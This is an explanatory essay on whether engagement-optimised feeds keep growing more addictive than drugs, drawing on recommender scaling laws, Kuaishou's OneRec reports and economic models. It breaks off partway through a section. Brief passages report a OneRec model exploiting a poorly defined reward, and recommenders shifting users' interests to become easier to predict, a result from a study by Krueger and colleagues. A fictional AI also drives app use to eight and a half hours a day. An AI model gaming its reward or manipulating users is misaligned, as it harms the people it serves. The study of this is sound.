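# Do Engagement-Optimised Feeds Become Ever More Addictive? How They Compare with Addictive Substances

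## What the claim says and how a feed works

A social media feed is a stream of posts or videos that a ranking model chooses and orders for each viewer. The model is software trained on records of people's past behaviour to predict what the viewer will do next. TikTok's For You page, YouTube's recommendations and Instagram's Explore page all work this way. The companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they gain when people watch longer and come back sooner, and they train their models with that in mind. Comparisons with addictive drugs are now common. The phrase "digital heroin" has appeared in academic work, and a Los Angeles trial over social media ended in a verdict in 2026.

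Most of these comparisons concern how strongly feeds hold people now. A more ambitious claim is that feeds will keep getting more addictive. In the strongest version of this argument, a ranking model learns from every swipe of every viewer, and each round of training lowers its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what viewers did. Better predictions let the model pick items that hold people better, and the process never finishes, because engineers keep whatever raises use and drop the rest. The feed must therefore move steadily toward whatever people find hardest to put down. Drugs have no such mechanism; nicotine acts on the body as it did a century ago and doesn't adapt to the smoker. The conclusion is that feeds will become more addictive than drugs, however the two compare today.

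Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford University who treats addiction, told the German broadcaster DW that the algorithms evolve "the perfect drug of choice for each unique person in real time". She added that novelty overcomes the boredom that comes with tolerance, the need for a larger dose to get the same effect. If she is right, the most obvious limit on how addictive a feed can become is gone. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025), a paper on manipulative design at the large platforms, makes the more modest claim that companies build personalised recommenders to keep people on the platform for as long as possible. That could be true even if a feed's pull had stayed the same for ten years. The argument about falling loss tries to show that the pull grows over time.

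### One turn of the cycle

Companies keep many details private, but the outline of how a feed works is public. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced it together from research papers, company documentation and the internal Facebook files that Frances Haugen leaked. He found the big platforms far more alike than different.

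When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidates, the items it might show. The inventory, meaning everything the feed could show at that moment, may run to billions of items, too many to score while the person waits. A quick, rough first pass therefore cuts it to a few hundred. This pass need not be accurate, since it only selects items and a later step orders them. X, formerly Twitter, draws its candidates from the accounts the viewer follows and from a pool of posts from the whole platform.

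Next, the ranking model scores each candidate. By engagement Narayanan means any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, and the model's task is to predict those actions: will this viewer like the post, comment on it, share it, watch to the end? It does so by looking at how similar people responded to similar posts. The platform then combines the predictions into one number, roughly

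score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

where each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. X's current feed has the same form, with a model derived from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, producing the probabilities. X released the code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report, which adds that these predictions have taken the place of hand-built features.

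On Facebook, training produced the probabilities in that formula, but people chose the weights. In 2018 the company introduced a target called "meaningful social interactions", in which a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like. It then found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Both decisions changed what the feed favoured, and neither involved the model's loss. The same is true of YouTube's decision in 2012 to rank by expected watch time instead of optimising for clicks, which had filled the site with lurid thumbnails.

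A candidate's place in the feed depends on more than its score. Engineers spread out posts from the same person, because sorting by score alone would let one or two favourite accounts fill the screen. They also mix in unfamiliar material to give the model data on whether the viewer likes it, and TikTok does a good deal of this.

The viewer now watches, swipes or leaves, and the platform logs it. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos of 20 seconds on average and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Few of those records involve any deliberate judgement. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than thumbs-up votes and surveys because watches were orders of magnitude more numerous. TikTok viewers don't even have to click on a video to choose it, because swiping brings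 up the next one.

Engineers use the new logs to retrain the model, and the cycle starts again. Nobody involved needs to know why an item holds people's attention. Platforms employ psychologists, but according to Narayanan their expertise goes into the interface, and very little of it into the ranking, which mostly searches for patterns in behaviour. His example is advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that a picture counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the system doesn't record everyone else's disgust. Because the process doesn't depend on anyone understanding why an item works, it might well find ways to hold attention that no designer would have thought of, which is part of what makes the drift argument plausible.

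The last step happens less often but matters at least as much. When engineers have a new version of the model, a new weight or a new layout, they run an A/B test, in which they give the change to one random group of users and not to another. They often compare how many people in each group open the app on a given day. If the change raises that number, they usually keep it. These results can strongly influence what a company deploys, as they did at Facebook in early 2021. The company had asked users which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

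Most A/B tests, though, run for far less than six months, so they miss effects that take longer to appear. In one of its rare long tests, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. If Facebook had stopped the test early, it would have kept a change that was driving users away.

### Loss and engagement are different numbers

The argument moves quickly from "the loss falls" to "the feed holds people better", but loss and engagement are different quantities. An engagement metric is a logged behaviour that the company uses as a target, such as watch time, likes, shares or return visits. Loss measures the model's error in predicting such behaviour.

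Take a viewer who meets three videos, with watch time as the metric. She watches them for 30, 25 and 5 seconds. The model had predicted 40, 20 and 10. A common way to compute a loss is to square each error and take the average:

(10² + 5² + 5²) / 3 = 50

Engineers retrain the model, and for the same three videos it now predicts 32, 24 and 6. The loss becomes

(2² + 1² + 1²) / 3 = 2

That is a large improvement in the model, but the engagement metric is 60 seconds in both cases because the viewer has already watched the videos. The old and new models would also put the three videos in the same order. The better model may or may not lead to more watching tomorrow, a question usually missing from the popular version of the argument.

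Two selection processes shape a feed. Training selects for accurate prediction, while A/B testing selects directly for more engagement, whatever its cause. The A/B tests therefore probably give better support than the training loss for the claim that feeds become ever more addictive, even though the loss is what makes the increase seem inevitable.

Narayanan reports that the chance of a user engaging with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, the outlier. He says the rates are low because people are hard to predict, and that the systems are much better at predicting what a large crowd or a small niche will respond to in aggregate. The figures may understate interest, since a person can watch a video to the end without pressing anything. Still, they fit poorly with the idea that a feed is a perfect drug for each person. A feed can work despite many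 misses because viewers can skip a post with one swipe.

### Three senses of "addictive"

People who call a feed addictive may mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about the evidence comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest sense of "addictive" is captured time, meaning how much time the product takes up, whatever the user thinks of it. Two hours of cookery videos every evening count as a lot of captured time even if the viewer is glad to have watched them. Platforms can measure captured time directly from their logs, and it is close to the measure used to pick winners in the A/B tests.

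Unwanted use is use that a person, on reflection, would rather not have had. Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers over an angry video, enjoying it in the moment and regretting it later. The platform logs this as a success, so a researcher can learn of her regret only by asking her or by observing what she does when offered a way to limit her use.

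The strongest sense is problematic use, which means use with loss of control and harm to daily life (lost sleep, failed courses, neglected people). Researchers measure it with questionnaires modelled on clinical ones. Problematic use need not correspond closely to hours spent online. Someone whose job or friends are online may spend half the day there without meeting the description, while someone else may meet it with much less use.

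The current DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, has no diagnosis for social media use and lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes gaming disorder as a diagnosis but has no equivalent for social media.

For now, "social media addiction" is a research and everyday term, not a formal diagnosis. Its absence from diagnostic manuals does not settle whether the condition exists, because manuals change slowly and gaming disorder was added only recently. When a study reports a rate of TikTok addiction, the figure is the share of participants who scored above a cut-off that researchers chose.

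### Where the argument came from

The oldest idea behind the claim comes from the study of animal behaviour. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that birds would try to brood artificial eggs much bigger than their own, even in preference to the real ones. In nature a larger egg is usually the better one to brood, and the birds' response has no built-in upper limit because no real egg was ever that large. An exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one is now called a superstimulus.

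Later writers stretched Tinbergen's term. *The age of superstimuli* (2018), a blog essay, uses it much more loosely, for roughly any set of sensory inputs that has a large effect on thought or behaviour, usually because it amplifies something humans evolved to respond to. An experimenter working with eggs knows what the natural cue is and which way to exaggerate it, but in a fifteen-second video of a stranger repairing a watch, it is hard to identify the cue, let alone the direction in which to exaggerate it. The analogy makes it plausible that some stimuli are stronger than anything in nature, but it gives no reason to think that for every stimulus there is a stronger one.

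In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality, turned the idea into an argument about markets. His main examples were the candy bar, which contains more sugar, salt and fat than any ancestral food, and the online game, which at least three people had by then played without rest until they died. He argued that competition pushes companies to keep making their products more addictive even after they become harmful. A company that lives on subscriptions needs its players to keep their jobs, so it might do best with a game that most customers merely enjoy. But a rival that makes its game 5% more addictive may, he suggested, take half of that company's customers. Both figures are illustrative and do not come from data. The reasoning arguably applies more strongly to a feed, which is free to viewers and so does not depend on their paying a monthly bill, although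 advertisers do need an audience with some money to spend.

Readers at the time raised objections that are still interesting. One said that he found some games far more gripping than most people do, and for that reason had never bought World of Warcraft. If enough susceptible people behave like him, the most addictive product loses customers. Another made an early version of the contrast with drugs, remarking that new street drugs appear only now and then, whereas software can evolve much faster. Against that contrast, a third noted that today's drugs are far stronger than the mild beers, wines and herbs that people once had.

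Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, argued in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010) that technological progress means making things do more of what people want, and that this process works just as well on things people do not want to want. His examples were opium becoming heroin, checkers becoming World of Warcraft, and television becoming more engaging but still unable to compete with Facebook. In the terms used above, he was describing unwanted use. He expected the world to grow more addictive over the following forty years, as it had over the previous forty, unless the technologies behind addictive things follow different laws from technology in general.

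Graham also warned that things people already use can become addictive, so being wary of new things is not enough. He wrote that he had avoided most addictions but became addicted to the internet because it became addictive while he was already using it. A drinker can rely on what he learned last year about the same beer more safely than a user can rely on what he learned about the same app. The company may change how the app ranks posts within a single day.

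Graham acknowledged that societies develop resistance to addictions, which he called antibodies. Smoking went from normal to seedy as customs and then laws changed, but this took about a hundred years, and he worried that new addictions would arrive faster than customs could form. He relies on observation and a sense of the trend. He doesn't measure addictiveness in 1970 or 2010, and he treats the acceleration as something no one doubts.

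Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in artificial intelligence, have since focused on the race between temptation and people's defences against it. One argued that the attention-grabbing power of systems on the internet is growing faster than any normal person's ability to resist it, so people who value their time should ration their internet access more than they usually do. Another wrote a short story about Miro, whose favourite app lets an AI system run its ranking. The system rewrites the algorithms many times an hour and keeps the versions that work, and average use climbs to eight and a half hours a day. The writer thought something like this could happen within two years and without human-level AI.

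The story is not evidence about real feeds, but it contains an observation that the simple argument lacks. Viewers who got a perfect feed logged out and never returned, so the system settled on an endless run of videos that were just interesting enough, rather than more and more thrilling. Miro keeps watching, though he is plainly not enjoying himself. If engagement works that way, a feed can hold viewers better without being a stronger stimulus, and it might take up more of their time even as each item grew blander.

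The replies were mixed. One reader thought the outcome amounted to a chronic misery of the kind that farming and factory work had also brought, along with large benefits that the story left out. Another reported clicking by reflex on one of the post's YouTube links and being stopped by a blocking tool installed for that purpose. Defences therefore exist, at least among people who already read about the problem. Neither the story nor the argument about rationing measures how fast the systems or the defences improve, so the claim that one outpaces the other remains a judgement.

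In their essays, Yudkowsky attributes the process to competition and Graham attributes it to technological progress. Neither argument depends on a learning algorithm. The appeal to a falling loss was added later, and it makes what had been a tendency of markets, which customs or competitors might restrain, look like a mathematical property of the software.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument needs the following.

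1. Training keeps lowering the loss. This is false if the error settles at a floor that viewers' own unpredictability sets, or if changing tastes undo each gain.
2. A lower loss means that the feed picks items that hold viewers better. This is false if a model can become more accurate without putting more gripping items at the top.
3. Someone can always find or make stronger content. This is false if there is a ceiling on how strongly anything on a phone screen can act on a person.
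4. Viewers do not adapt away from it. This is false if habituation (the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus), self-imposed limits or quitting cancel the gains.
5. Content that holds viewers better is more addictive. This is false if the extra time is time that people are glad to have spent, with no rise in unwanted or problematic use.
6. A drug undergoes no such process. This is false if producers and sellers also make drugs stronger or more habit-forming over the years in response to demand.

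If the first four premises all hold, they support only a conclusion about how much time feeds capture. The fifth adds what makes the word "addictive" alarming. Because the claim is that feeds become *ever* more addictive, every premise must keep holding over time. If a feed improved rapidly for five years and then levelled off, most people would say it had become more addictive, but it would still refute the argument as stated.

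The claim also depends less on its two premises about loss than it appears to. If A/B tests keep whatever raises use, a company could increase engagement for years with a model whose loss had stopped falling, by changing weights, notifications or the length of videos. This is Yudkowsky's market argument applied to companies with better measurement tools. Arguing this way means giving up the claim that the drift is mathematically guaranteed, and it still requires evidence that stronger content remains available, that viewers stay, and that what keeps them watching also harms them or goes against their wishes.

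Feeds could be growing more addictive whether or not drugs are. But the idea that a feed must eventually overtake a drug depends on the premise that the drug stays equally addictive. Graham gives this argument awkward support, because his opening examples of things that progress has made more addictive are hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack.

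## Whether a falling loss means stronger content

The argument begins with the claims that training keeps lowering the loss and that a lower loss yields items that hold viewers better. Both claims are partly true, but they conflate three different quantities. Loss is the model's prediction error. Selected engagement is how much people watch, like or share the items the model shows them. Pull is how strongly a particular item would hold a particular viewer, however it reached her.

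A feed can raise engagement with the videos it selects without any video becoming more engaging. If the model learns that a viewer likes chess, it shows her more chess and she watches for longer, even though the chess videos are the same as last week's. The feed has become harder for her to put down, but only because it matches her tastes better. That improvement ends once she is seeing the videos that suit her best, so better matching alone cannot produce a steady drift toward stronger stimuli.

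### Better predictions of boredom

The loss can also fall without any change in what people see. Suppose a model scores 1,000 videos for one viewer. It correctly predicts a 60% chance that she will watch each of ten videos to the end, but it predicts 20% for each of the other 990, when the true figure is 5%. After more training, it predicts the correct 5% for those 990. Its average squared error on them drops from 0.07 to just under 0.05, and because they make up 99% of the set, the total loss drops by almost a third. The top ten videos are the same as before, so a feed that shows her only those ten does not change.

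Real improvements are rarely so one-sided, and a model that gets better at recognising dull videos will sometimes remove one from the top ten. Still, people don't engage with most of what a feed shows them, so most training records show no engagement. Much of any fall in the loss probably comes from predicting more accurately which videos people will ignore.

A video can also score higher on engagement without having a stronger pull on viewers. According to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal. Videos under 15 seconds are easier to finish, and he suggests this may be why they continued to dominate the platform after TikTok dropped its length limit. If 90% of viewers finish a ten-second clip and 40% finish a ten-minute film, the clip has the higher completion rate, but that doesn't show it is the stronger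 stimulus.

### What Kuaishou's experiments show

Some of the most detailed public evidence on how these quantities relate comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users. Its OneRec system generates recommendations in roughly the way a language model generates text (*OneRec Technical Report*, 2025). Engineers first train it to predict which video comes next in records of what users were shown. The old recommender chose those videos, so a model that only learns to predict them becomes a good imitation of the old recommender and, in the engineers' view, cannot outperform it.

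To improve OneRec further, the engineers used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that a separate reward model scores highly. In a week-long A/B test on the main app, the resulting system kept people in the app 0.01% longer than the old one, which is effectively no difference. When the engineers also used the reward model to select from the videos that OneRec generated, the gain was 0.54%. The improvement came from adding a step that selected for engagement after the generator had been trained.

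Even a score designed to stand for engagement can rise with little increase in engagement itself. In another of these experiments, the engineers changed which version of the model produced the practice examples for reinforcement learning. The predicted rate of viewing rose by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward, which the model had started to exploit.

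The results also depend heavily on the reward, which people chose, as they chose Facebook's weights. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training the next version of the system. With a learned reward that blends many goals, comments on the main app rose by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%, relative to the first OneRec. With a reward based mainly on playing time, comments rose by only 0.9% and time in the app by 0.30%.

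The loss still matters, because a model that predicts badly has little basis for selecting content. OneRec-V2's engineers credit part of its gains to its better base model.

### Why the loss does not fall for ever

In the boredom example, the model that predicted the true 5% chance still had a squared error of almost 0.05. More training cannot remove that error, because one time in twenty the viewer watches to the end for reasons that are not in the model's inputs. More generally, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that, for the kind of loss that language models use, even the best possible predictor cannot get below the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once it has all its inputs. A viewer's reaction to a video may depend on how tired she is or who has just walked into the room, and a feed has only indirect evidence about either.

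The floor depends on the inputs, however. If an app records more about its users, some of what looked like chance becomes predictable. Kuaishou's engineers compared two versions of a OneRec model. One saw only the identities of 256 videos a user had responded well to, while the other also had details such as authors, playing times and a much longer history. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives a lower loss for the second version, and the estimated chance of a like on the videos it chose was 13% higher. In *LLaTTE* (2026), a study of advertisement ranking, extending the user's history improved predictions more per unit of computing than any other change. A company can therefore keep lowering its floor as long as it finds informative things to record, though the floor will not reach zero unless people are fully predictable.

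Above the floor, progress tends to follow a curve that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing, data or model size, L∞ is the floor, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls towards the floor as C grows. The part of the loss that training can still remove is A × C^(−α). If α is 0.1, each halving of that part takes about a thousand times as much C.

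Exponents of that size occur in recommenders. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a click-prediction model, of the kind Meta uses in production, on 5 million to 5 billion examples. The exponents for data were between 0.09 and 0.12. The fitted floor was about 98% of the lowest loss in any run, so unlimited resources would have improved on their best model by about 2%. Making the model larger had already almost stopped helping.

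They limited that last result, from 2022, to the design they studied, and later designs have done better. In 2024 another group at Meta introduced HSTU, which treats a person's actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a successor, ULTRA-HSTU, has an exponent for training compute 3.09 times as large as HSTU's. If HSTU's exponent were 0.1, halving the removable loss would take about a thousand times the computing with HSTU and about nine times with ULTRA-HSTU.

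Kuaishou's results show that, within a single design, further increases in model size lower the loss by less. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives losses, with the amount of data held fixed, of 3.57 for a model with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 3.27 for 1 billion and 3.19 for 8 billion. The tenfold increase to 1 billion lowered the loss by 0.30, and the eightfold increase to 8 billion lowered it by 0.08, of which the final doubling contributed 0.01. The curve fitted to these results levels off at 3.13 for that amount of data. Kuaishou deployed the version with 1 billion parameters. *OneLive* (2026) reports the same slowing for the company's live-stream recommender, for which the engineers chose 0.08 billion parameters because of the constraints of running it online.

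More data would lower the 3.13, but data has diminishing returns too. A fit in the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), which covers an openly released relative of OneRec, separates the effects of model size N and data D:

L(N, D) = 0.42 + 502 / N^0.33 + 7.02 / D^0.19

Under this formula, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about forty times as much data. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) likewise finds that data, rather than model size, is the bottleneck for recommendation. The formula's floor of 0.42 is much lower than the 1.69 usually quoted for ordinary text. This does not show that viewers are more predictable than prose, because the training material includes captions and other structured descriptions of videos, which are easier to predict than a person's next choice. The engineers also warn that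 their experiments were small and that they started from an existing language model, so the formula partly reflects that model's earlier training.

Other papers from 2026 find the same regularity, with fewer signs that the loss will stop falling. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to optimisers, models and data, and the loss kept following a power law, with different coefficients for each change. In *Kunlun* (2026) the loss falls by a fixed amount each time computing grows by a fixed factor. Extended far enough, that line would take the loss below zero, which is impossible, so it can only describe the range that engineers have measured. All of these curves can fairly be read the same way. They give good reason to expect a rich company to keep lowering its loss for some years, at a steeply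 rising cost, but no reason to expect the fall to continue for ever.

### Retraining to stay in place

The scaling curves also don't account for change over time. Viewers' interests shift and new videos arrive every minute, so a model that engineers don't update gets worse. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou's training system takes in about 18 billion examples a day. The model improves rapidly over the first 10 billion or so, little more than half a day's worth, and then markedly more slowly, though it is still improving past 100 billion. Kuaishou nevertheless keeps training on live data. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* says the main purpose of one such stage is to capture changes in users' interests while keeping the model close to its original training.

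Each round of training can therefore lower the loss without improving prediction in the long run. Suppose a model's loss rises from 0.64 to 0.70 over a month as tastes change, and retraining brings it back to 0.64. If this happened every month for ten years, the loss would fall with each retraining, but the feed would be no better at prediction than at the start. Long-run comparisons are also difficult. Kuaishou's engineers note that the same metric can differ between periods because the incoming data has changed, so they only compare models that ran at the same time.

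The loss can also fall because the viewers have changed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. They built a small test to see which kinds of training lead to the second. A learner has to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for both is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, it predicts that number less well, but the other becomes easier to predict in the next round.

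Under ordinary training, the learners did not exploit this opportunity. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often did exploit it. In a simulated news feed, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would shift interests, so it cannot show how much this happens on real platforms. The result is still worrying because a company's A/B tests look somewhat like that outer loop, since they also choose between whole systems by results that build up over time. But a viewer who is easier to predict isn't necessarily harder to pull away from the feed, since someone who always leaves after three videos is also very predictable.

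### What better prediction can buy

A simple model of selection shows how much a falling loss could achieve if the rest of the argument held. Suppose the true appeal of items to a viewer follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ranking model scores each item on the same scale, and its scores correlate with true appeal at r, where 0 means guesswork and 1 means perfect prediction. The feed shows the highest-scoring of n items.

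A very high score is partly merit and partly luck, so an item that scores s will on average have an appeal of only r × s. The expected appeal of the pick is therefore

expected appeal = r × M(n)

where M(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws. It is about 3.24 for a thousand items and 4.86 for a million. If the model turns its scores into the best available predictions, its squared-error loss is 1 − r².

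| Correlation r | Loss | Appeal of the pick, 1,000 items | Appeal of the pick, 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.92 | 4.38 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

With a thousand items, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the loss from 0.75 to 0.64 and makes the pick a fifth more appealing, so in this case the argument is correct that a lower loss means a stronger pick. But once prediction is perfect, the pick is the best item in the set, with an appeal of 3.24, and further training cannot improve it. The gains also shrink as the loss falls. Cutting the loss by 0.11 from 0.75 raises the pick's appeal by 0.32, while the same cut from 0.19 would raise it by only 0.19.

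Inventory size matters as much as accuracy. At r = 0.6, going from a thousand items to a million raises the pick to 2.92. With only a thousand items, r would have to rise to 0.9 to reach the same value, which would mean cutting the loss by 70%. As a rough comparison, making OneRec-V2's model eighty times larger cut its loss by 11%, though the two losses measure different things.

Kuaishou ran a similar experiment, described in the *OneRec Technical Report*. Engineers took a OneRec model without reinforcement learning and varied only how many candidates it generated for each request. Watch time was 1.62% above that of the old system with 32 candidates and 6.32% above it with 512. The trained model, and therefore its loss, was the same both times. With 512 candidates, people also viewed 15.5% fewer videos than under the old system, so they spent longer on each. In a separate offline test, going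 from 512 candidates to 1,024 brought only marginal gains, as expected when M(n) grows so slowly. Generating more candidates and having more videos to draw from both raise the number of items competing for the top place, though the two aren't quite the same.

A larger inventory helps only if the system can identify the good videos in it, which is harder for new videos because they have little or no viewing history. When OneRec-V2 handled every request from a test group, views of such videos fell by 45% on the main app, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*. A real feed might therefore gain less from many new videos than the example implies.

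The example also overstates the feed's appeal because the feed picks only one video. If a person watches 100 of the 1,000 videos, their average appeal is about 1.75, even with perfect prediction, because the best ones run out. If no new videos are added, the feed becomes less appealing the more she uses it.

### If a few items are far more gripping than the rest

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, but some videos may be far more gripping than that distribution would predict. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan cites figures showing that an account's most viewed video has on average 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times as many on YouTube. Views exaggerate differences in appeal, because a small early lead can grow as the platform and its users pass a video on. He shows a simulation in which the same post spreads widely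 in one run and much less in another through chance alone.

Suppose instead that the chance of an item exceeding a given level of appeal is inversely proportional to the cube of that level, a common form of heavy tail. The best of a thousand items would be about 14 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 155. Making the inventory a thousand times larger would make the best item roughly ten times as appealing, compared with one and a half times under the bell curve.

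If the tails are heavy, the correlation r no longer determines how good the pick is, because a model can be accurate about thousands of ordinary videos and miss the one extraordinary one. The model could also get much better at spotting extraordinary videos while its average loss hardly changed, if the loss mostly reflected the ordinary ones. A flat loss curve would therefore not prove that the feed had stopped improving, which helps the argument. But this also weakens the link between loss and pull that the argument relies on.

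A fixed inventory contains a best item for each viewer, however appeal is distributed across the items, and even a perfect model can do no more than find it. Watch time also cannot exceed 24 hours a day. A feed's pull can keep growing after its predictions stop improving only if stronger items keep arriving or viewers change so that the same items hold their attention more strongly.

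## How creators, competition and generated video change what a feed can show

To keep getting more addictive, a feed needs a supply of increasingly compelling items. Creators might provide them as they learn what ranks well. Competition between companies might also lead to more compelling items, and software can now generate video clips without filming.

### Creators who compete to be picked

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled competition between creators as a game, a situation where each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality, which viewers like, and how much into tricks, such as a lurid thumbnail or a gratuitous insult, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the viewer. Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. The platform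 shows each viewer the item with the highest engagement score, provided that they would rather watch it than do something else. The winning creator gets a prize worth 1, but every creator spends the effort whether they win or not.

In the simplest version, with q for quality and s for tricks:

engagement = q + s

viewer's benefit = q − s/t + α

creator's cost = q + γ × s

Here t is the viewer's tolerance of tricks, α is her benefit from an item made with no effort, and γ, which is below 1, is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. She watches only if her benefit is at least zero.

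Let t and α both be 1, and let γ be 0.1. A creator who puts nothing into quality can use tricks up to a level of 1, where the viewer's benefit falls to zero and any more tricks would lose her. He needs quality of 0.5 to keep her if he uses tricks of 1.5. This second item is better made and gets twice the engagement (2 instead of 1), but her benefit is still zero. Quality and tricks rise together at equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing only his own choice, because higher quality lets a creator use more tricks without losing the viewer. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers all have the same tolerance and tricks cost something to produce, an item with more tricks never has lower quality than an item with fewer.

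With the same numbers, engagement has a ceiling. No creator will spend more than the prize is worth, so the most engaging item has quality of about 0.82, tricks of about 1.82 and engagement of about 2.64. Creators vary their choices below that level, but they have no reason to exceed it, however long they compete. Doubling the prize or halving all production costs would raise maximum engagement to about 4.45. In this model, content becomes more engaging when audiences grow or production gets cheaper. Both have probably happened on real platforms, but neither has to continue.

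Ranking by engagement can leave viewers worse off than picking at random from the items they would accept. Random selection gives creators no reason to put effort into tricks or quality, so the viewer in the example gets her basic benefit of 1. Under engagement ranking, if tricks take no effort, creators add them until her benefit is zero. The proof covers viewers who all have the same tolerance and would benefit even from an item made with no effort. With two kinds of viewer whose tolerances are not too far apart, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random selection.

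More surprisingly, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This cannot happen with a fixed set of items, but the set changes once creators respond to the ranking. If viewers differ widely in how many tricks they tolerate, an item with enough tricks for the most tolerant drives the others away, so each creator aims at one kind of viewer. With N kinds, a creator can hope to win only about 1/N of the audience, and so invests less. In one family of cases, the average quality that people consume is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and two thirds under quality ranking. But when viewers are all alike, engagement ranking yields at least as much engagement as quality ranking. A company with a varied audience might therefore gain from rewarding quality, if it could observe it. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional feedback from users could provide a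 rough measure.

They also find that, when viewers are alike, the average quality people consume falls as tricks become harder to produce. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example, the quality of the top item drops from 0.82 to 0.33, because creators still need tricks to win and have less left over for quality. They conclude that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, which makes gaming easier. This is doubtful advice for someone worried about addictive content, because the top item in the same example has a higher level of tricks when they are easy to produce (1.82) than when they are hard (1.33).

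The evidence from real posts is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged how angry each tweet's writer seemed. They treated anger as a proxy for tricks and likes as a proxy for quality, and found a correlation between anger and likes of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. For non-political tweets, the correlations were 0.05 and close to zero, respectively. Likes can overstate quality because they are also a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better made than calm ones.

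Viewers in the model also have a good deal of self-control. They know what an item is worth to them before they watch it, and they refuse it if it would leave them worse off. In a version for watch time, which borrows from work by Kleinberg and colleagues, items can be "moreish", which means they keep a viewer's impulsive side watching after she has stopped benefiting. That comes close to unwanted use, but she still stays away if she expects the whole experience to be bad for her. Someone who underestimates how a feed will affect her would tolerate more tricks than viewers in the model do, so the ceiling would be higher.

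### Companies that compete for the same hours

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that competition pushes companies to make their products more addictive. In *Addictive Platforms*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) worked out when this is true. In their model, a more addictive service gives a person less value from joining but more from each extra minute she spends on it. She sees how addictive each service is, chooses which ones to join, and divides her time among them. The services are free and earn money in proportion to the time she spends on them.

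One formula they use for the value of a service is

value = 1 − e^(−(a − d))

where a is the time she spends on it and d is its addictiveness. A service with a d of 0.2 is like a harmless one with a handicap. She has to spend 0.2 units of time just to reach the point where the harmless service would have started, and because she is behind, each further minute is worth more to her. The economists offer habit as one reason why a service might work like this, since past use can raise the standard against which a person judges present use. Their examples of addictive features include intrusive notifications, infinite scrolling and the randomised "loot boxes" in video games.

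The effect of competition depends on how much time there is to fight over. If each unit of time also costs the viewer 0.5, because she could be doing something else with it, solving the model gives these results:

| Time available | Number of services | Addictiveness of each | Viewer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

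When the viewer has only 0.6 units of time, a single service gets all of it without being addictive, so its owner gains nothing by making it addictive. With two services, each company can take time from the other by making its own service slightly more addictive. Both do so, neither ends up with a larger share, and the viewer is worse off.

With 1.0 units the comparison reverses. A monopolist can now get more of her time by raising addictiveness, and does so until she is barely willing to join. Two rivals can't raise it that far, because she could drop either one and spend the time on the other.

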